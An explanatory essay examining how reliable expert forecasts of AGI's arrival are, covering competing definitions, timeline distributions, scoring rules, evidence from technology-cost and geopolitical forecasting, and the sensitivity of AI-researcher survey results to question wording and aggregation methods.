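# How reliable are expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive?

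## What does a forecast of AGI's arrival say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. AI researchers, professional forecasters and a few modelling groups publish estimates of when it will arrive, and governments, companies and people choosing careers plan around them. A careful estimate is a timeline distribution, a set of probabilities for AGI having arrived by each future year, but the public usually hears only a single year taken from it. To judge whether such a distribution is reliable, one has to know which event the forecaster had in mind and what would count as having been right about it, and neither is obvious.

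### Which event?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and can take over industrial or military work that otherwise needs a person. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

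Definitions have multiplied since. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports from December 2024 describe a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines it as systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), set the bar at the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult and measure it with adapted human psychometric tests in ten areas. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare AI with people skilled at each task. As Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, their "competent" level begins at the 50th percentile of those people and their "expert" level at the 90th. A fairly narrow product could conceivably pass the profit test if it had enough customers, and a system could pass the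 psychometric test without anyone finding a way to employ it.

The problem with this looseness became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh replied that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither executive had named a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had announced AGI's arrival in 2023, because language models could already do things nobody had directly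 trained them to do. Informed people therefore disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023, arrived in 2026 or is still to come, and much of their disagreement is about what the term means.

The concept of AGI can still be useful even if its boundary is vague. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud that hikers see on a distant mountain. From the valley they can plan to climb through it, but once the mist starts to thicken, they can't name the step at which they entered. A few years of ambiguity about when AGI arrives matter much more for a forecast of 2028 than for one of 2070.

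Surveys of researchers try to define precisely what is being forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when machines, without any human help, can do every task better than people can and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". They are also stricter than most definitions of AGI, since "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. One would expect the two dates to be nearly the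 same, because a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who introduced the term, meant AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Todd notes that a system could qualify without being general if it were superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs.

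These definitions refer to different stages of AGI's arrival. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when widely used products contain it; and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between stages can be long. American factories took up electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Uptake can be quick, though, as when ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

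Whether AGI has arrived can depend on which stage of development a definition requires. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI for its panel of experts and superforecasters (people selected for accurate past forecasts) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. Under this definition, AGI would not have arrived if a laboratory built such a system but kept it for its own use, or could run it only at ten times the cost of that labour.

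### How to read a timeline distribution

Ruth, an invented forecaster writing at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2036 and 90% by the end of 2060. To estimate her probabilities for other years, an analyst draws a smooth curve through these three points. Grace and colleagues did this for each of their respondents using gamma distributions, a standard family of curves, and then averaged the results. On one such curve, Ruth's probability reaches 61% by the end of 2039 and 81% by the end of 2049. The chance that AGI arrives during any period is the probability at its end minus the probability at its start.

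| Period | Chance that AGI has arrived by the end | Chance that it arrives within the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030–2039 | 61% | 51% |
| 2040–2049 | 81% | 20% |
| 2050 or later | | 19% |

Ruth's median date, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving, is 2036. Suppose Karl has the same median but gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2034 and a 90% chance by the end of 2039. Their forecasts would look the same in a headline, but Ruth sees a 10% chance that AGI arrives within three years and a nearly 20% chance that it takes until 2050 or later, and Karl all but rules out both. Anyone deciding whether to begin a ten-year research programme needs to know which forecast to believe, and the median doesn't help them decide.

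Real distributions mostly look like Ruth's, with an early peak and a long tail to the right. Forethought's essay discusses one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AGI soon, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, the span from the 10% year to the 90% year, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. His distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Ord remarks that academics hope people will interpret a named year as a median, but most people interpret it as the point after which they can complain if AGI hasn't arrived.

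A median can also come with a condition attached. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's much-quoted year, 2050, is the median *if that happens*. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%, and its unconditional median falls some years later. (The sum is rough, because the median answers to two separate questions need not multiply neatly.)

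### How to grade a probability

Nobody can judge a 70% forecast right or wrong from one event. Over many forecasts, researchers can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred unrelated events and about seventy of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

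Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, which are formulas for grading a probability once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, in its simplest form, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A lower score is better under both rules.

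| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. Suppose she believes 70%. If she states 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Her expected logarithmic score also worsens, from 0.61 to 0.76. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize extreme confidence. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

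### One event, one date

All of this depends on having many outcomes, and AGI arrives only once. Sarma and colleagues call this the calibration problem: no forecast of AGI has resolved yet, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Even when AGI arrives, the date won't settle whether forecasters were well calibrated.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2036. Ruth's curve gave that year about 5% and Karl's gave it about 20%, so Karl gets the better logarithmic score, roughly 1.6 against 3.1 (lower is better). The score doesn't show whether he was justified in choosing so narrow a window. He may have had excellent evidence, or he may have picked a number and been lucky. If AGI instead arrives in 2031, a year to which Karl gave far less than 1%, his score is very poor. A single outcome can therefore count heavily against a forecaster who gave it almost no chance, and it gives some reason to prefer one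 forecaster to another. It can't show that either was calibrated, because calibration depends on how often things happen across many forecasts. Ruth's forecast is even harder to fault. Arrival in 2031, 2036 or 2055 would fall inside her 80% interval, and if 2036 passes without AGI, she can fairly say that she gave that a 50% chance.

Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem. Two thousand researchers may each give a probability distribution for AGI's arrival, but there is still only one outcome to score them against, and if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they will all be wrong. A good record on other questions isn't a full substitute either. Sarma and colleagues warn that a person who is well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a given test score within the year, may not be well calibrated on a vague question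 about a distant event. Given the argument over Astra, people may even disagree about which arrival date to score forecasts against. The Forecasting Research Institute dealt with that by letting a majority of its own panel decide the question, which gives a clear answer, but only about the panel's opinion.

### Accurate, well supported, useful

People who call a forecast "reliable" may mean that it is accurate, well supported or useful, and a forecast can be one of these without being the others. The meteorologist Allan Murphy drew a similar distinction for weather forecasts in *What is a good forecast?* (1993). He separated consistency (the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement), quality (it matches what happened) and value (people who use it make better decisions). Quality and value correspond closely to accuracy and usefulness. Consistency is a weaker requirement than being well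 supported, because a forecaster can honestly report a judgement that has little support.

In the 2036 case, Karl's forecast was accurate whether or not he had any grounds for it. Someone who gives a fair die a one in six chance of landing on four has excellent grounds, but no single throw can prove her right. A forecast's usefulness depends on the decision. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the neighbouring volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. A 20% estimate is enough for planning an evacuation, even if the true figure might be 10% or 30%. But Sarma and colleagues observe that a 20% estimate alone gives little indication of whether a particular course of action would change the odds, and for AGI that is often what a government wants to know.

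Nobody can check the accuracy of an AGI forecast until AGI arrives, and even then the event will provide only a limited test. For now, people can mostly examine just the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast, which in published timelines come from four sources. Surveys collect the judgements of AI researchers or experienced forecasters. Base-rate forecasts start from how often comparable things have happened, such as a research field reaching a long-pursued goal. Computing-power models estimate how much computation AGI would need, often by comparison with the human brain, and project when developers will be able to afford it. Trend models extend the growth of a measured ability of AI systems, such as the length of the software tasks they can finish, to a level that the modeller equates with AGI.

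## What makes a quantitative forecast well grounded?

In some fields, forecasters learn within days or years how good their probabilities were, so they can also tell people how far wrong they usually are. Technology costs are a particularly useful comparison for AGI because they depend on inventions that nobody has made yet and on trends that sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well a very simple method would have predicted these costs in *How predictable is technological progress?*

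### Predicting a cost and the likely error

Farmer and Lafond gathered yearly costs (in a few cases prices) for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer. Many of these costs fell by a roughly steady percentage each year. This pattern generalizes Moore's law, the prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar modules and nearly 40% for transistors.

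The researchers kept the 53 technologies whose costs had clearly fallen and dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. This makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because they chose the technologies by looking at each complete series, and a forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which costs would keep falling.

Their model uses the logarithm of cost, so that a fall of a given percentage is always a step of the same size. Each year the log cost moves by a fixed amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate, whereas in an ordinary trend-line model an unusually cheap year has no effect on the next one.

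To test the model, Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts. In a hindcast, the researcher gives a model only the data up to some past date and compares its predictions with what is already known to have followed. They took the average of the last five annual changes in log cost and extended it up to 20 years ahead. Doing this from every possible starting year in every series produced 6,391 forecasts. (Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. Farmer and Lafond allowed for that by simulating artificial data sets with the same overlaps.)

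They predicted the size of the errors as well as the costs. Suppose σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m is the number of years of data and τ is the number of years ahead. A forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and τ independent shocks have a combined variance of σ²τ. The forecaster has also had to estimate the drift from m past changes, and that estimate has a variance of σ²/m. Any mistake in it is repeated every year, so after τ years it contributes a variance of σ²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

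variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

With σ = 0.1 and ten years of data, the formula gives these results:

| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from uncertain drift | Standard deviation | Same error as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.77 | 2.2 |

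The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift matters more, and at 20 years it accounts for two-thirds of the variance. If the cost has been falling by about 10% a year, the central forecast for 20 years ahead is 14% of today's cost. The range within two standard deviations of that forecast is 3% to 64%, so a forecaster can be fairly sure that the technology will be much cheaper but have little idea of its price.

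In the hindcasts, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice what Farmer and Lafond expected, even after they allowed for having to estimate σ from so few years. This is probably because shocks aren't independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond added this kind of correlation, with the same strength for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly all horizons up to 20 years. In the example above, the correction raises the standard deviation from 0.27 to about 0.36 at five years and from 0.77 to about 1.04 at twenty.

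They chose the strength of that correlation to fit the errors, so some of the agreement is built in. Estimating it directly from the cost series gave a much lower value, which fitted the errors poorly. Still, a single value had to fit the errors at 20 horizons at once, and it might easily have failed. There was some evidence that, beyond about 11 years, costs fell more slowly than the method predicted.

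Farmer and Lafond can use this record to attach a meaningful probability to a new forecast. From 33 years of data on solar modules, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level. Expert opinion came with no such measure of its likely error. They note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

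They found that the faster a technology's cost fell, the more erratic its path tended to be, which is a warning for anyone who extrapolates a fast-moving technology. The yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.02 for milk, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. All these forecasts concern things that already existed and had a price each year, so they don't show that anyone can predict when a new capability will first appear.

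### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Most AGI forecasts depend at least partly on somebody's judgement. Psychologists have a fairly good account of when experienced people's judgements are worth trusting. Much of it comes from a collaboration between Daniel Kahneman, who had documented errors in intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

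An experienced neonatal nurse meets both conditions. Nurses in one study could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. A stock picker fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's rise, the price would already reflect it. Practice doesn't help the stock picker, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

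Daily weather forecasting meets both conditions unusually well. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning has 365 outcomes a year to learn from. But even weather forecasters predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals being skilled at one task and poor at a neighbouring one, often without noticing the boundary. Professionals can feel just as confident on the wrong side of it. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt that he understood each candidate even after statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

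AI researchers probably have fractionated expertise too. They can find out fairly quickly whether a training method works, but so far the only clear feedback on AGI forecasts has come from years that passed without AGI. Researchers may therefore know a great deal about AI systems but have little skill at predicting when AGI will arrive.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that expertise depends on the task as well as the person. According to Kahneman and Klein, he listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters as showing real expertise, and stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts as doing poorly. Experts did better when they judged things rather than human behaviour, when the task was repetitive and they received feedback, and when they could break a problem into parts. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting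 AI*, applied these characteristics to AI timelines and found only one that was clearly favourable, which was that people expect some errors. They added that experts could improve their chances of predicting well by breaking the problem down or by building models and calibrating them on data.

Formal models have a good record against unaided judgement. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which mechanical prediction beat clinicians in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8. The main advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case. But a reliable formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The success of formulas that had all of these isn't enough reason to trust a model of AGI's arrival.

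### How accuracy changes over 25 years

Kahneman and Klein considered long-range political forecasting close to hopeless. They relied on work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts struggled to beat well-informed outsiders. But Tetlock's main results covered forecasts of only one to five years. In 1988 and 1997 he also asked some people for probabilities 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. He could score these forecasts by 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

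The questions were about which countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, and which borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The benchmark is a forecaster who always states the true frequency of such events over the period. This benchmark is demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

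| Years ahead | Nuclear: benchmark | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: benchmark | Borders: non-experts | Borders: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts on both subjects became less accurate the further ahead they reached, but expertise helped only with the nuclear forecasts. Over 25 years, nuclear experts still had half the benchmark's error. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters on that subject, and by 25 years both groups were only slightly ahead of the benchmark. Tetlock and colleagues plausibly suggest that expertise helped more with the nuclear forecasts because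 the engineering needed to build a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes.

The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and only 15 participants counted as nuclear experts. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, changed nuclear status. The study is enough to refute the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead, but it gives no reason to assume that experts in a particular field can.

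### Five tests for a forecast

These cases suggest five things to ask of any quantitative forecast, including one about AGI.

1. Has the forecaster defined the target? People should be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. A price per watt passes easily, and so does a declared nuclear test.
2. Have comparable cases already been resolved? Farmer and Lafond had 53 technologies, and a weather forecaster has thousands of days.
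3. Did the forecaster fix the form of the model before testing it? Someone who tries twenty curves on ten data points will probably find one that fits, whether or not it can predict anything.
4. Has anyone measured the error? That means comparing earlier forecasts with outcomes, preferably over the same horizon, because accuracy at one year doesn't establish accuracy at twenty.
5. Does the conclusion survive reasonable changes of assumption? The exact median may move, but a claim such as "probably within ten years" shouldn't depend on one debatable choice.

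The first test is hard to meet for forecasts of distant events. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if the agency that measured the quantity stops measuring it reliably. Forecasts of an AI system's score on a particular benchmark carry the same risk, because the benchmark may be out of use by the time the forecast falls due.

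Even Farmer and Lafond don't fully pass the third test, because they added the correlation between shocks after seeing a pattern in the data. Their central forecasts didn't depend on it, but their stated uncertainty did, and only new data could properly test that uncertainty. Models with more adjustable parts, such as the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, need closer scrutiny on this point. That model extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

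They did well on the fifth test. They discarded a random half of the technologies, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that errors grew with the forecast horizon in much the same way. When they used up to 16 years of data instead of 5, the errors shrank about as much as the model implied.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the Moore's-law method with Wright's law, which predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount, so an analyst who got the same answer from both would have learned little about whether it was right. Two AGI forecasting models that use the same trend may likewise agree because they share a mistake.

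### Forecasting something that has never happened

AGI has never arrived before, so no forecast of it can fully pass the second or fourth test. The tests could be called unfair to new events for that reason, but that doesn't make every date equally plausible. Tetlock and colleagues make a similar point about long-range forecasting in general. To give past patterns and good track records no weight, one would have to be certain that some abrupt break had made them worthless, and nobody can justify that certainty.

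Farmer and Lafond give an example of how a tested trend can support a forecast of something new. They imagined a rival to solar modules that cost a third as much in 2013 and wasn't getting any cheaper on average. Solar had never been cheaper than this rival, but their method could still estimate the probability that it would be by each future year. That probability passed 50% after about 11 years. They could forecast this new event because it only required a familiar quantity, the cost of solar modules, to fall below a known level.

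An AGI forecaster can try to do the same, and can check parts of the forecast early against milestones expected within a year or two. Computing power and the length of tasks that AI can finish are both measurable, but no past case shows how much of either is enough for AGI. The forecaster has to estimate that threshold by judgement, and the final distribution should include uncertainty about both the threshold and the trend. The formula for cost errors leaves out uncertainty about the threshold, so a timeline distribution based only on the trend's error is too narrow.

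The objection is right, but a forecast can be better than guessing and still be badly wrong about the chance of a sudden break. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear experts gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the non-experts gave 13%. No such attack occurred, and the experts scored better. Had one occurred by 2007, the experts' average Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts.

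## Do surveys of AI researchers yield a stable answer?

AI researchers have had almost no feedback on their AGI dates, so nobody can yet check a survey of those dates against outcomes. A weaker test is possible now. If researchers have a settled view of when AGI will arrive, they should give roughly the same date however a survey words the question, and any reasonable way of combining their answers should produce roughly the same result.

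The best data on whether researchers' answers are stable come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an earlier survey, in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. ESPAI's advantage is that it gives randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question, so analysts can see how much the wording changes the forecast dates.

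### Who answers

In the autumn of 2023, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people, all the researchers they could contact who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. The team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid particularly attracting people worried about AI's risks, and paid people to take part. About 15% (2,778 people) did, which is a fairly normal response rate. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but surveys with invitation lists this long could expect only about 10%. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page. To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, so 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL.

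Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded to the survey. When Grace (2024) posted a summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the survey's well-known results on risk, but only indirect evidence about its forecast dates.

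A modest difference in views between respondents and non-respondents could change the result a lot. Suppose half of respondents expect HLMI within 20 years, but only 30% of non-respondents would have said so. With a 15% response rate, the share in the whole field would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30% = 33%. Nobody knows whether there is a difference of that size, or in which direction it would run. The one relevant difference that AI Impacts could measure suggests that the published date is slightly too late. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

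AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest survey in the series, from 2024, and its subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 answers are more useful for testing stability because an independent analyst has processed them in several ways.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

ESPAI has two forms of timing question, and each respondent sees only one form throughout. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years form, they give the probability that it will have happened within a set number of years (10, 20 and 40 for HLMI). Someone with a definite timeline distribution in mind would describe the same distribution in either form.

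The median answers for HLMI in 2023 describe two quite different curves.

| Chance of HLMI | When people had to name a year | When people had to name a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | within 5 years | within 10 years |
| 30% | | within 20 years |
| 50% | within 20 years | within 40 years |
| 90% | within 50 years | |

Researchers who were given a year and asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by then put both a 10% and a 50% chance twice as far in the future as those who were given a probability and asked for a year. The gap remains when analysts use the full answers instead of only the medians. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the average reached a 50% chance after 34 years for the group asked for probabilities and after 17 years for the group asked for years.

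The team had seen the same effect in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which form gives more accurate answers, so they weight the two equally. That is fair, but it makes the survey's famous date of 2047 depend partly on how the team chose to run the survey. Using only the fixed-probabilities form would have given a date of about 2040, while using only the fixed-years form would have given about 2057.

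The form of the question affects forecasts even for a familiar job, so the effect isn't due only to the difficulty of picturing HLMI, a machine that can do everything. When the survey asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, about 85% of the respondents who had to name the year for a 50% chance gave 2043 or earlier. Among those who had to name a probability for 2043, the median answer was only 50%.

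### Every task or every job

The gap between the combined 50% dates for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116) is even larger. Among respondents asked for a probability, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The gap between the 50% dates was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list some differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That seems unlikely to explain much of a 69-year gap, because respondents would have to think a severe disruption very likely. The people asked about FAOL had also just estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had been asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last. (The largest group of suggestions,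 91, was in computing and mathematics, their own field.) Thinking about hard cases may well have made full automation seem further away.

Respondents may also have read the questions differently. Some may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would replace their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. If so, researchers were giving sensible answers to two different questions, and the 69-year gap would partly reflect a real delay. The gap is more worrying if the earlier questions about particular jobs caused it, because that would suggest that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from whatever they had just been thinking about. The data can't separate these explanations.

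Articles that report a date from the surveys usually give only the earlier one, for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and omit the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey, looked at 20 articles that cited it. Of the seven that reported either date, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), by AI Impacts, also led with the HLMI date and admitted that it was "biasedly" leaving out the FAOL answers, which had been strikingly later in 2016.

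### Turning 2,778 people's answers into one curve

The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. AI Impacts publishes the anonymized data, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested how much the results change under different methods.

Each respondent gives only three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Such a curve has only two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. Some fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

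Some of the fits were poor because the team minimized the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats changing 90% to almost 100% as no worse than changing 50% to 60%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

The next step, combining everyone's curves, matters much more. The simplest method is to take the average probability for each year, but differences between small probabilities barely affect an average. Suppose two forecasters give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. If the first becomes far more sceptical and drops to 0.1%, the average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%.

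| The two forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes, even though one forecaster now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds, an alternative that many specialists recommend, changes much more. The calculation first converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 10% becomes 1/9. The square root of their product is about 0.0335, which converts back to a probability of 0.0335/1.0335, or 3.2%. Replacing 1% with 0.1% lowers the result to 1.0%.

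The arithmetic mean is barely affected by how close to zero the sceptic's answer is, which loses most of her information if she has good reason to say 0.1%, but limits the error if she is overconfident. For ESPAI the choice is partly forced, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else answered. An analyst can prevent this by capping extreme answers, but the result then depends heavily on where the cap is. Adamczewski found that the arithmetic mean of the ESPAI answers roughly matches a geometric mean in which every probability below 10% counts as 10% and every probability above 90% counts as 90%. He considers that much capping extreme, especially since half of the respondents had been asked for their 10% and 90% dates.

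Averaging the years is no better, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

That left Adamczewski with the mean or the median of the probabilities for each year, which can differ a lot. For the probability of FAOL within 50 years, the mean answer was 25% and the median was 10%, because most people gave low numbers and a minority gave very high ones. By 2080 the fitted curves split into two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. An average of about 50% around 2110 therefore mostly reflects disagreement between people who think FAOL will almost certainly have arrived by then and people who think it almost certainly won't have, with few who think the chances are about even.

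Adamczewski's preferred analysis uses the median and weights HLMI and FAOL equally, because Adamczewski sees them as two ways of asking about the same event.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure for the FAOL median is 2110, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.)

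The combined forecast looks more certain than the separate ones. Its middle 60% covers 55 years, compared with 79 for HLMI alone and nearly 800 for FAOL alone. The range is narrower because the median ignores how extreme the most extreme respondents are, not because anyone has learned anything new about AI. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean, and chose it mainly for convenience. The 2073 date also depends on the equal weights. If the two questions refer to different events, the combined curve isn't a forecast of either.

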